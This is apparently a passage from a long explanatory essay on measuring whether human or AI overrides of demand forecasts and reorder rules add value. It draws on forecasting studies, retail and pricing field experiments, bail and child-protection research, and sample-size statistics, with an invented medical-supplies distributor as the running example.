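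Downward overrides helped everywhere, while upward ones made the average error worse. Fildes and Goodwin blame the upward errors on optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward overrides went in the wrong direction, because demand turned out to be lower than the software's forecast.

The error measure accounts for some of the gap. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of demand, while one that is too high can miss by any amount, so percentage errors favour whoever lowers a forecast. For the manufacturers, upward overrides reduced the median error, so a minority of very bad ones caused the rise in the average. But planners also moved forecasts in the right direction more often when they lowered them, and that result doesn't depend on percentage errors. Among the manufacturers' larger overrides, 79% of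 the downward ones and 74% of the upward ones went the right way. Among the smaller ones, the shares were 63% and 55%.

Fildes and Goodwin claim that banning upward overrides would have increased the manufacturers' gain from 3.6 points to more than 20. This seems too high given the 2006 figures. Downward overrides reduced the error by 20.3 points, but made up fewer than half of all overrides. The gain from a ban would have been about 9.3 points when averaged over the same 7,405 changed forecasts as the 3.6-point gain.

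The retailer's results look disastrous because its planners often built a safety margin into their forecasts, raising 500 to something like 550 so that the shop would rarely run out. This habit is hard to break. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports an experiment in which 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, tended to forecast too much during promotions when the company had a high target for keeping products in stock. It also cites earlier experiments in which forecasters did much the same even when the researchers told them to give the most likely demand and paid them for accuracy.

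The size of an override matters as well as its direction. In the 2009 study, larger overrides tended to improve accuracy more, and smaller ones often damaged it. Fildes and Goodwin explain this by saying that a large change takes courage, so planners make one only when they have good information, whereas many small changes only show that someone has reviewed the forecast. In an MIT thesis, Jeffrey Baker divided 703 overrides at a sporting goods retailer into four groups by size. The smallest quarter made little difference, large downward changes helped, and large upward ones hurt. He attributes the large upward changes to pressure to match the company's financial goals, so a large override does not necessarily reflect good information.

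Banning small overrides would save time but might not improve the forecasts. When Fildes and colleagues tested such a ban on data they had set aside, cancelling the smaller half of the manufacturers' overrides raised the average error from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward changes and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. Halving every override reduced the error of upward changes to 38.1% but raised that of downward ones to 49.3%, so a correction has to fit the particular bias.

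It is less clear whether planners had any information that the software lacked. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Results varied widely. Fahimnia and colleagues report rates of improvement in accuracy from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information missing from the model. An earlier version of their study found that planners responded more to figures on their screens, such as the last forecast error and their own last adjustment. Planners who raised a forecast one month tended to raise it again the next.

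This evidence is indirect because none of the datasets recorded why planners made their changes. They therefore can't be used to distinguish a planner who correctly spotted a broken leg from one who made a lucky guess. Of the companies Fildes and Goodwin surveyed, 69% claimed to record reasons, but none of the four they observed did so effectively.

### The choice of baseline

The retailer's downward overrides show how much a result can depend on the baseline. Their average error was more than 12 points lower than the software's, but 4 points higher than that of a naive forecast, which assumes each week will be like the last. The planners were partly making up for bad software. Fildes and colleagues describe the four companies' software as far from best practice and poorly tuned.

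A skill score has the same weakness. In the delivery example, a forecaster who always says 20% knows nothing about any particular delivery and has a skill of zero against the past rate. Against a constant baseline of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, the same forecaster has a skill of 1 − 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.36.

Comparing one company's accuracy with another's is no safer. In *What Management Must Know About Forecasting*, Gilliland describes an imaginary "Company X" that tops an industry ranking, so everyone copies its methods. But its demand was easy to predict, and a moving average would have been more accurate. For the distributor, an AI system with an average error of 10% on saline may be worse than one with an error of 40% on a product that hospitals order only in emergencies.

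The naive forecast can be hard to beat. According to Foresight, a forecasting journal, surprisingly few entrants beat it in the 2024 VN1 competition. But following it can lead to poor plans. If the distributor sold 1,000 cases in the last week of December and 100 in the first week of January, a naive forecast would make it plan for 1,000 a week and then for 100. For everyday use, Gilliland suggests a steadier method, such as a moving average, which the company should score alongside the naive forecast.

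An AI system can look good simply because the rule it replaces is out of date. Suppose that the distributor last updated its reorder levels three years ago, and that demand has grown by a fifth since then. A system that raises every order by 20% would comfortably beat the rule, but so would the same rule with updated levels, which a clerk could set in an afternoon. The distributor should update the rule before the test and leave it unchanged until the test ends. It should also score the buyers' actual orders, because the system would replace them.

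### Accuracy and money

A more accurate forecast can cost more. Suppose the distributor stocks exactly what it forecasts, each missing case of saline costs it 50 dollars in emergency purchases, and each surplus case costs 2 dollars to store. One system always forecasts 40 cases too many, which costs 80 dollars a week. Another is right in half the weeks and 20 cases too low in the others. Its average error is 10 cases, a quarter of the first system's, but it costs an average of 500 dollars a week.

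With these costs, the distributor should stock well above the most likely demand. An extra case is worth stocking as long as the chance that nobody will need it is below 50 / 52, so the distributor should hold enough to cover demand in about 96% of weeks. The previous section used the same calculation to set the threshold for a single order. The retailer's planners were right to want such a margin, but according to Fildes and Goodwin, they made the mistake of mixing it into the forecast without working out how large it should be. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first and then adjusting for costs.

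Accuracy is a particularly bad guide for products that rarely sell. *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting* gives an example from the forecaster Steve Morlidge. If a product has no demand in at least half of all periods, forecasting zero every time produces the lowest average absolute error. A distributor that followed this forecast for a rarely ordered surgical item would score very well but have none in stock.

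The studies of planners suggest trusting downward overrides more than upward ones, but for saline, downward overrides are the ones that could lead to a supply failure. The distributor can use these findings to decide which overrides to examine first, but they do not justify relaxing its limits on saline.

### The case against forecast value added

*A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) argues that the method is useful for showing once how poor human overrides are, but wasteful as a permanent routine. Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, which sells supply chain software and would benefit if companies relied less on manual changes. Gilliland, the method's best-known advocate, also had a commercial interest, as a marketing manager for SAS's forecasting software.

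Doherty's most serious objection is that the method can't show why an override worked. A marketing manager may raise the forecast for apples because of a new slogan, and sales may then rise because of the weather. The score goes up even though the reason was wrong. Doherty concludes that changes are only ever lucky or unlucky, however long a company collects data.

That goes too far. Raising or lowering a forecast by 50 cases at random adds an average of 50², or 2,500, to its squared error. Luck can hide the damage for a few weeks but not indefinitely, so a gain that persists over a long record is evidence that the changes contain some information. The information may be trivial, as when a system only corrects for a model that always forecasts too low. Adding a bias-corrected version of the model to the comparison would reveal this. Doherty is right that the score alone can't show why the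 changes helped, which matters when an organisation wants to know whether the gain will continue.

He also objects that the method rewards accuracy instead of profit, ignores the range of possible outcomes, and invites gaming. A sales department judged by its value added may change forecasts just to look useful. The first two objections apply to the usual error measure, not to step-by-step comparison itself, because a company can compare dollar costs or ranked probability scores at each step instead. Gaming is harder to prevent, but a company can reduce it by scoring every decision, including decisions to leave the forecast alone.

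Doherty also argues that forecasting should be automatic. He cites the M5 competition, based on sales at Walmart, in which the 50 best entries all used machine learning. This is a good reason to use a strong model as the baseline, but it is weaker evidence against overrides, because the competition compared forecasting methods and did not test planners who knew a specific, decisive fact that the model lacked.

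Foresight published several replies in the same issue. In *FVA*, Baker (2024) called the method the gold standard for collaborative forecasting. Sologubova (2024) also defended it in *FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable*. In *Using FVA the Right Way*, De Kok (2024) discussed how companies apply it. Gilliland had already accepted part of the financial objection in his 2010 book, where he doubted that an analyst who improves accuracy by one percentage point is worth the salary.

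In one of Gilliland's examples, a consensus forecast does worse than the alternative in 11 weeks out of 13. He advises managers to investigate the consensus meeting and then decide whether to fix or abolish it, while Doherty would abolish it at once. The score can't settle this disagreement, because neither of them set a threshold beforehand. An evidence standard would have specified how many losing weeks were enough to abolish the meeting.

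### When an AI system makes the overrides

The calculation is the same whether a planner or an AI system makes the override. The distributor logs the naive forecast, the model's forecast, the AI system's adjusted forecast and the outcome, then compares the errors or costs. It should also break the results down by the direction and size of the override, because averages hid large differences in the studies of planners.

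The findings about people may not apply to AI systems. The four companies' data date from 2003 to 2005, and their software was weak, so overrides had more to correct than they would with a modern model. Planners also had sales colleagues in the room and financial targets to meet. An AI system may have no upward bias, or a stronger one, depending on its training and instructions. Only tests of AI systems that revise an ordering rule can show which is true.

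Small overrides could be a bigger problem with software than with people, because a planner gets tired and lets some forecasts through, while an AI system can easily change all 50 orders every week. Baker suggests comparing the size of each override with the product's normal variation. A change of 250 cases is 2.5 times the standard deviation of weekly demand if that standard deviation is 100 cases, but half of it if it is 500. He used this ratio, together with the model's past accuracy and the override's direction, to predict which overrides would add value, and was right about 80% of the time. Judging that result requires knowing how many of the overrides failed. If 80% of them had failed, a program that rejected all of them would have been right just as often.

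An AI system also makes it easier to find out whether overrides rely on information that the model lacked. The distributor can run the same system twice, once with the hospitals' emails and once without, whereas a human planner can't forget an email. If the overrides are equally good without the emails, the emails contributed nothing, and a better formula might work as well as the system. If the gain disappears, the system was probably using them. The distributor can also require the system to log the fact behind each override before the order goes out, so that a buyer can later check, for example, whether the theatres really closed. This check would catch false reasons, but even a true reason may not be what produced the override.

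Demand forecasts are the easiest to score, because the distributor can compare every forecast with the same demand. But the distributor may only know what it sold. If the system forecasts 300 cases, the distributor stocks 300 and hospitals want 450, the sales record will show 300 and the forecast will look perfect. The distributor therefore has to record the orders it could not fill. The system's purchases are harder to score, because the accounts never include what the rule's order would have cost. Field experiments that assign overrides at random can supply the comparison, but a distributor with only an ordinary log has to estimate it.

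## Finding out what would have happened otherwise

Plans are harder to score than forecasts because the distributor never sees what would have happened if it had made the other decision. The value of an override is the difference between that counterfactual outcome and the actual one.

The distributor can sometimes work out what would have happened if the AI system had chosen differently. Suppose the system orders 900 cases of saline when the reorder rule gives 650. If the distributor had no saline in stock and hospitals wanted 800 cases that week, the rule's order would have left them 150 short. But if the system turns down a cheap offer from an unfamiliar supplier, nobody learns whether the supplier would have delivered on time.

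### Selectively observed outcomes

An outcome is selectively observed when the decision determines whether anyone sees it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call this the selective labels problem. Their example is a judge who demands cash bail and so never learns how the person would have behaved if released without it.

Suppose suppliers offer the invented distributor 100 discounted shipments in a year, and 87 of them would arrive on time. Each on-time shipment saves 2,000 dollars and each late one costs 5,000.

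| Who chooses | Offers accepted | Arrived on time | Success rate on record | Good offers refused (not on record) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 40 | 36 | 90% | 51 | 52,000 dollars |
| Buyers | 80 | 70 | 87.5% | 17 | 90,000 dollars |
| Nobody: accept every offer | 100 | 87 | 87% | 0 | 109,000 dollars |

The AI system has the highest success rate but the smallest gain. Its main mistake was refusing 51 good offers, which a record of deliveries doesn't show. The buyers' record also overstates their performance, though by less, since they too earned less than they would have by accepting every offer.

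Comparing the system and the buyers at the same acceptance rate would be fairer. If the 80 offers that the system ranks highest lead to on-time deliveries more often than the 80 that the buyers accepted, the system is better at judging offers, whatever the right number to accept. But the buyers would have refused some of the system's 80, so the outcomes of those offers are missing. An organisation can fill such gaps by shadow operation, random assignment or reweighting its log, but each method depends on assumptions that can fail.

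### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the system runs on live cases and logs its decisions, but nobody carries them out. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls this technique silent deployment and describes it as recording what a tool would have recommended in cases where people do not see its output. The system's mistakes do no harm, so the distributor can use shadow operation even for saline.

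The distributor then has to calculate what each logged order would have cost. As before, suppose a missing case costs 50 dollars and a surplus case costs 2. With an empty shelf and demand for 800 cases, the rule's order of 650 costs 7,500 dollars. The system's logged order of 900 would have cost 200, so the shadow record shows a saving of 7,300 dollars. This is correct only if the larger order would have changed nothing else.

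It would first have changed the stock. Under the rule, the shelf is empty again the following week, so the system logs another order for 900 cases. Had the distributor placed the first order, 100 cases would have been left over and the system would have ordered only 800. This kind of log records only the system's first decisions in situations that the buyers created, so it never shows whether the system can recover from its own mistakes. The distributor can fix this by keeping a simulated stock count for the system and updating it as if every logged order had gone through.

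Simulated stock doesn't help when the plan changes demand. After a shortage, hospitals may protect themselves by ordering more than they need. If 200 of the 1,000 cases ordered the next week are padding, the distributor will score the system against demand that the system's order would have prevented. Nobody can say exactly how much of the demand was padding.

Shadow operation similarly misses the effect of an order on prices. An order for 10,000 cases might exhaust a supplier's cheap stock, yet the shadow log would record every case at the quoted price. A fund that sells a large block of shares pushes the price down, but a sale on paper does not. Shadow operation is therefore most reliable for small orders in large markets and least reliable for large, unusual orders, where discretion matters most.

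### Random assignment

The distributor could instead randomly assign each product to the AI system or the buyers, carry out both sets of decisions and compare the average costs. Neither side would get easier products except by chance, and the effect of chance shrinks as the number of products grows.

According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, such a comparison requires that any factor influencing both the assignment and the outcome be on record, and that every case have some chance of receiving either assignment. A lottery guarantees both conditions. They also assume that the assignment of one case does not affect the outcome of another, which a lottery cannot guarantee. If the system runs out of one brand of glove, hospitals may buy a second brand that the buyers manage, and the buyers' results will improve without any improvement in their planning. Assigning close substitutes as a group reduces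 this problem.

One case can also affect later ones. If the system and the buyers alternated weekly, each would inherit the other's stock, so each product should stay with either the system or the buyers for months.

Seeing an AI system's advice may change people's habits. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. A buyer who sees advice on half of her orders may apply what she learns to the rest, or may gradually stop checking the advice. Either would bias a comparison between the two halves. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of cases. Some always have the tool, some never do, and the others start or stop at staggered times. This design separates the effect of first using the tool from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it, but it gives less precise estimates, and a distributor with a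 handful of buyers would struggle to fill the groups.

### Reweighting logged decisions

An organisation can sometimes use old decisions to score a plan that nobody followed. It takes the logged decisions that match the plan and weights each one by 1 divided by the probability that it was taken. A decision that had a one-in-four chance counts four times, because it also stands in for three similar cases in which the organisation did something else.

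Suppose the distributor's software chose at random each week for 100 weeks between the rule's order and an extra-large one, with the extra-large order more likely when there was a storm warning.

| Week | Order | Probability | Number of weeks | Average cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Extra-large | 1/4 | 20 | 300 dollars | 4 |
| Calm | Rule's | 3/4 | 60 | 100 dollars | 4/3 |
| Storm warning | Extra-large | 3/4 | 15 | 500 dollars | 4/3 |
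| Storm warning | Rule's | 1/4 | 5 | 2,500 dollars | 4 |

The raw averages are about 386 dollars for extra-large orders and 285 for the rule's, so the rule looks cheaper. But 15 of the 35 extra-large orders fell in storm weeks, which were expensive anyway. Reweighting gives the cost of following one policy in all 100 weeks:

Always the rule's order: (60 × 4/3 × 100 + 5 × 4 × 2,500) / 100 = 580 dollars

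Always extra-large: (20 × 4 × 300 + 15 × 4/3 × 500) / 100 = 340 dollars

Now suppose that the AI system would place an extra-large order only after a storm warning. Its plan agrees with 75 of the logged weeks, and the other 25 drop out:

(60 × 4/3 × 100 + 15 × 4/3 × 500) / 100 = 180 dollars

The distributor actually spent an average of 320 dollars, so the system's plan would have saved about 140 dollars a week.

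The calculation is accurate only if the probabilities are. Here the software recorded them, but most companies would have to estimate them from what their buyers did in similar weeks. If a buyer placed an extra-large order because a hospital telephoned, and the log omits the call, that week will be wrongly matched with weeks when no hospital called, and the weights will be wrong. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied this problem using records from 5,269 meetings between college advisers and students. They estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that an algorithm would lack, such as a student's money troubles. They also prove that logs alone cannot establish whether experts are successfully using such context to target their help. Reweighting is therefore least reliable when people act on good reasons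 that the logs don't record.

Weighting also fails if the plan calls for something the organisation never did. If a fixed reorder rule always orders 650 cases at a given stock count, an order of 900 has zero probability, and no weight can make up for the missing evidence. Small probabilities are almost as bad. In the example, five stormy weeks supply $50,000 of the $58,000 estimate for the rule, so one unusual storm could change it a great deal. The distributor can prevent both problems by randomising a small share of its orders for products such as gloves, where mistakes cost little, and recording the probability of each order.

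### Experiments in shops

Several companies have randomised whether people's overrides take effect. For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha worked with an American car-parts retailer whose algorithm recommended removing slow-selling products from its shelves. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

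Overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. The losses came entirely from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. For products that were new to the market, overrides increased profit by more than 23%. Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute this gain to buyers hearing from suppliers which parts are selling to dealers, when an algorithm has no sales history to use for new parts. Interviews confirmed that such conversations were common, but the experiment did not test whether they caused the gain.

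A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that overrides increased profit by 4.92%. Here merchants changed the demand forecast, and an algorithm then calculated how much to stock. People may do better when they supply information and leave the calculation to software, but the two experiments differed in other ways, so they don't establish this.

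In their *Web Appendix*, Kesavan and colleagues divide the 17,476 products into ten groups by the previous year's gross margin. The top three groups account for about 107% of the gain, which means that overrides of the remaining products lost money on balance. The appendix also offers unusually direct evidence that the merchants knew something about particular products. Their changes added noise with a variance of about 2,361 to the forecasts but offset about 4,130 of the variance from the algorithm's own noise, and correcting a constant bias explained almost none of the improvement.

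*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two pricing experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four authors worked. An algorithm sets each product's discount in each country. Managers can override it, but only with a lower price and the same discount in every country. The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk, the company included only the half of the overrides that it expected to do worst, based on the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. It then blocked overrides for randomly chosen clusters of similar products without telling the managers. Clustering reduced the chance that customers would switch to a substitute in the other group.

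The second experiment included about 650,000 products in eight countries, lasted 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their quality. The figures below cover only products that managers tried to reprice.

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, lower-rated half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | −39% | −38% | −13% (may be chance) |
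| Second experiment, lower-rated half | −27% | −21% | +11% (may be chance) |
| Second experiment, higher-rated half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Managers' better overrides were clearly worth keeping, and the company could identify them in advance with a simple prediction. The 237% gain is less impressive than it looks because Huelden and colleagues measured it against a small total. Under the managers' prices, losses on one half of the products in that sample offset much of the profit on the other half. In the second experiment, the same kind of overrides produced a gain of only 11%, which could have been due to chance.

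The two-week experiment may also have been too short to measure the full effect of blocking price cuts. Managers often cut prices to clear stock that isn't selling, and the company sold far fewer clothes when it blocked the cuts. If it later had to sell the leftover clothes at a deeper discount, the experiment would have ended too early to record the loss. The car-parts trial is stronger in this respect because it lasted 12 months.

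### Bail and child protection

A court cannot easily override its judges at random, so Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, relied on the roughly random assignment of cases to judges. They studied a large American city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whom to release before trial. The court sees misconduct, such as a missed hearing or a new arrest, only among defendants whom the judges release. But judges face a similar mix of defendants, and lenient judges release people whom strict ones would detain. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate how often all defendants below a given risk score would have misbehaved if released. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

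The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm were no more experienced than their colleagues and overrode it about as often, for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in their use of information outside the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence on release.

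These results depend on extending the trend to defendants whom few judges release. Angelova and colleagues got similar answers with other methods of extrapolation and other definitions of misconduct, so the results are unlikely to be due to one modelling choice.

Ben-Michael and colleagues reached a different conclusion in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a lottery determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing it did not significantly improve decisions. The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, so they calculated the range of results that the data allowed and found that it would have done worse than the judge, imposing cash bail on more people who would not have offended. The two studies' conclusions may differ partly because the Wisconsin algorithm tended to be harsher than the judge, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. Grimon and Mills (2026)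 add in *Better Together?* that the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

Grimon and Mills ran a trial, with a sample of 4,681, in an American county's child-protection service. Teams of social workers had minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. For families chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of removal into foster care, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

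The lottery compared people who had the tool with people who didn't. Law and practicality ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have performed. They conclude that the teams with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have. One likely reason is that the score measured how much danger a child was in, while the workers could also consider whether an investigation would help. This conclusion is less secure than the 21% result, but it is the one that bears on whether to hand over authority to an algorithm.

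### A separate record for each decision-maker and kind of case

If the city's court had looked only at the average across all decision-makers, it would have abolished overrides, including those of the judges who improved on the algorithm. The car-parts retailer would have ignored its buyers about new parts, where they were most useful, if it had looked only at the average across all products. For the distributor, a good overall record on 50 products is weak evidence about saline if most of the savings came from gloves. The distributor should score the AI system separately on critical supplies, new products and routine ones. It should also score each buyer separately, because one of them may be better than the system.

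The same person can also do well on one kind of case and badly on another. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a model's advice on what shops should stock. Of their overrides, 7% were downward for shops the company owned, compared with 37% for independent shops, in line with the independent owners' preferences. The decisions for independent shops were worse because managers often left out products that would have sold. A manager's score would therefore depend partly on which shops she served.

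This makes comparisons between people unreliable unless those people handle similar cases. The judges did, because cases reached them more or less at random. Buyers usually specialise, and one who handles emergency supplies will have more shortages than one who handles gloves, even if she is better at the job. The distributor can compare each buyer's orders with what the AI system would have ordered for the same products, or rotate products between buyers by lottery. Dividing the record also leaves fewer decisions in each part, so the distributor will have to wait longer for a verdict on new products alone.

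### Success rates before and after correction

People often check an AI system's decisions before they take effect, and the results then reflect both the system and its checkers. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, separates the raw success rate, the share of the system's own outputs that are right, from the corrected rate after review. If a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, then

corrected rate = raw rate + (1 − raw rate) × c

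In Azevedo's example, the raw rate is 0.667 and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so the corrected rate is 0.90. Azevedo divides the corrected rate by the raw rate to get what he calls the masking index. Here it is 1.35, which means the system looks 35% more competent than it is.

Suppose the distributor's system proposes 300 orders, of which 200 are right, and a buyer repairs 70 of the 100 bad ones. The warehouse receives 270 good orders, a success rate of 90%. If the distributor therefore lets the system order without approval, it loses the buyer's repairs and the rate falls to 67%. Azevedo argues that authority should depend on the raw rate, before any repairs. He also works out how much review a target requires. If the raw rate is 55% and a reviewer catches 65% of the errors, people must check at least 85% of the outputs to reach a target of 80%. Checking half would give about 70%.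 This calculation is simple arithmetic, though Azevedo tested his wider theory mainly in simulations.

The formula assumes that reviewers' changes always improve things, which was not true of most of the judges in the bail study. If the buyer also spoils 70 of the 200 good orders, the corrected rate is 67%, the same as the raw rate. If she spoils more, the system looks worse than it is. The distributor therefore has to log every order as the system originally proposed it.

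Even then, the raw rate is hard to measure, because a correction does not prove that the original was wrong. When a buyer cuts an order from 900 cases to 650, nobody sees what would have happened with 900. The car-parts retailer and Zalando solved this by randomly choosing some overrides not to apply. The distributor can do the same for gloves. For saline, where an uncorrected mistake could close an operating theatre, it would have to rely on shadow operation with a simulated stock count, which gives a less certain answer.

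## How many decisions it takes to show better average performance

Even if the distributor scores every order correctly against the reorder rule, an average saving can be due to luck. An AI system that is no better than the rule will come out ahead in about half of all records. Before a trial, the distributor should therefore work out how many weeks of data it needs to tell a real saving from chance. The calculation below assumes that the distributor tests the result once, at the end, because checking the data repeatedly requires a different kind of test.

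### Sample size for paired differences

For each week, the distributor subtracts the cost of the system's orders from the cost of the rule's. The number of these weekly differences it needs is approximately

n = ((z_a + z_b) × s / d)²

Here d is the smallest average saving that the test should be able to detect, and s is the standard deviation of the weekly differences. The value of z_a depends on the accepted risk of approving a system that saves nothing, and is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. The value of z_b depends on the test's power, which is the chance of approving a system that saves d on average. For a power of 80%, z_b is 0.84.

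The five weeks in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 5,000 dollars, but five weeks are too few to estimate it well. Suppose a longer record shows that it is really 10,000 dollars. To detect an average saving of 2,000 dollars a week, the distributor needs

((1.645 + 0.84) × 10,000 / 2,000)² ≈ 155 weeks

This is about three years. With a standard deviation of 5,000 dollars, 39 weeks would have been enough.

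A saving half as large takes four times as long to detect, so detecting 1,000 dollars a week would take about 620 weeks, or 12 years. A cautious use of the break-even rule would take just as long. If the true saving is 2,000 dollars a week and the distributor wants to show that it is at least 1,000, the margin to detect is only 1,000 dollars.

A trial that is too short will often reject a good system. After 52 weeks, the observed average saving would have to be at least about $2,280 to pass the test, and a system that truly saves $2,000 on average would reach that only 42% of the time. Failing a one-year trial is therefore weak evidence that the system is useless.

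Pairing the costs week by week makes the test much shorter. A bad flu season raises costs whoever places the orders, and subtracting one cost from the other removes most of this shared variation. For example, if weekly costs have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars under both the system and the rule, and the two costs have a correlation of 0.875, the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars. If the distributor instead used the system in some weeks and the rule in others, it would need about 1,240 weeks of each. But the rule's costs are estimated using a simulated stock count. If the simulation makes the rule look 500 dollars a week more expensive than it is, every difference contains that error, and a longer trial will not remove it.

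### Effective sample size

A port strike or a sudden rise in freight prices can affect the savings on many products at once, so the 2,600 product orders in a 52-week record may provide less evidence than 2,600 independent decisions would. The effective sample size is the number of independent decisions that would provide as much information as these correlated orders.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they study patients from the same clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that the effective sample size is close to the number of patients if their characteristics have nothing to do with the clinic, and approaches the number of clinics if patients within each one are very similar. To find out where a study falls between these extremes, researchers calculate the design effect, for which *Cluster-randomized Studies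 in Educational Research* gives the formula

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between cases in the same group. With 50 orders a week and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The year's 2,600 orders are therefore worth about 440 independent ones, and counting them all as independent overstates the evidence about sixfold.

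The mistake would make the trial far too short. If the weekly total has a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars, this correlation implies a standard deviation of about 580 dollars for a single order, while the average saving per order is 40 dollars. With these figures, the sample-size formula gives about 1,310 orders, or 27 weeks instead of 155. A test that treats the orders as independent would also approve a useless system about 25% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. Analysing weekly totals avoids both errors, because the totals already include the correlation between products.

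Even a seemingly negligible correlation between cases in the same group matters when groups are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that a correlation of 0.01 increases the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, by 4% with 10 cases per group but makes it more than three times as large with 1,000. In *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation*, a survey of 536 people in 12 class sections, the answers would carry as much information as about 373 independent ones at a correlation of 0.01, but only about 100 at 0.10. The survey did not record which section each person was in, so nobody could calculate the real figure. The distributor should record the week and supplier of each order so that it can calculate its own.

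Adding more products therefore has a limited benefit. At a correlation of 0.1, 50 products are equivalent to about 8.5 independent orders a week, 500 are equivalent to 9.8, and no number of products is equivalent to more than 10. Adding more weeks, by contrast, keeps adding information as long as the weeks are independent.

### Correlation between weeks

Results from different weeks often aren't independent. If the system buys too much saline in one week, the surplus affects costs in the next, and a good guess about the flu season may improve results for two months. In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for comparing two forecasts that accounts for this dependence. The Diebold-Mariano test takes the difference between the two forecasts' losses in each period, averages these differences, and divides the average by a standard error that includes the covariance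 between periods. The loss can be a squared error, an absolute error or a cost in dollars.

Suppose the weekly differences have a variance of 100 million (a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars) and a correlation of 0.2 from one week to the next, which fades to 0.04 after two weeks and 0.008 after three. The variance that matters for the average is then

100 + 2 × (20 + 4 + 0.8 + ...) = 150 million

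This is 50% higher than before, so the distributor needs 232 weeks instead of 155.

Forecasts for several weeks ahead almost always have correlated errors. If the distributor forecasts demand four weeks ahead and updates the forecast every week, an unexpected theatre closure can spoil four forecasts in a row. A test that treated these as four independent failures would exaggerate the evidence. The Diebold-Mariano test corrects for this, but it has to estimate the covariances from the same record. With short records it tends to give false positives too often, so the trial still has to be long.

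### Minimum track record length

Investors usually measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Deng, Dulaney and McCann (2012), in *Sharpe Ratio Practice Note*, compare two investments, one with an average excess return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%, the other with 15% and 30%. The first has the higher ratio, 0.6 against 0.5, although it earns less. The distributor's average saving of 2,000 dollars, with a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars, corresponds to a weekly ratio of 0.2.

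Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, calculate how long a record must be before an observed ratio is significantly above a chosen benchmark. The minimum track record length is

1 + (1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²) × (z / (SR − SR*))²

SR is the observed ratio and SR* is the benchmark, both measured per period. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than equally large gains. Kurtosis measures how common extreme results are, and is 3 for a normal distribution (a bell curve).

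An annual ratio of 1 is a monthly ratio of about 0.289, because the average grows in proportion to time while the standard deviation grows with its square root. Against a benchmark of zero, normal monthly returns require

1 + (1 + 0.042) × (1.645 / 0.289)² ≈ 35 months

With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the requirement rises to

1 + (1 + 0.289 + 0.104) × (1.645 / 0.289)² ≈ 46 months

Negative skewness makes a record less reliable because a lucky period without a large loss leaves the average too high and the standard deviation too low, and both errors inflate the ratio. An ordering system that saves a little in most weeks and occasionally loses a lot would have the same problem. But the formula uses the skewness seen in the record, so it can't correct for a kind of loss that hasn't happened yet.

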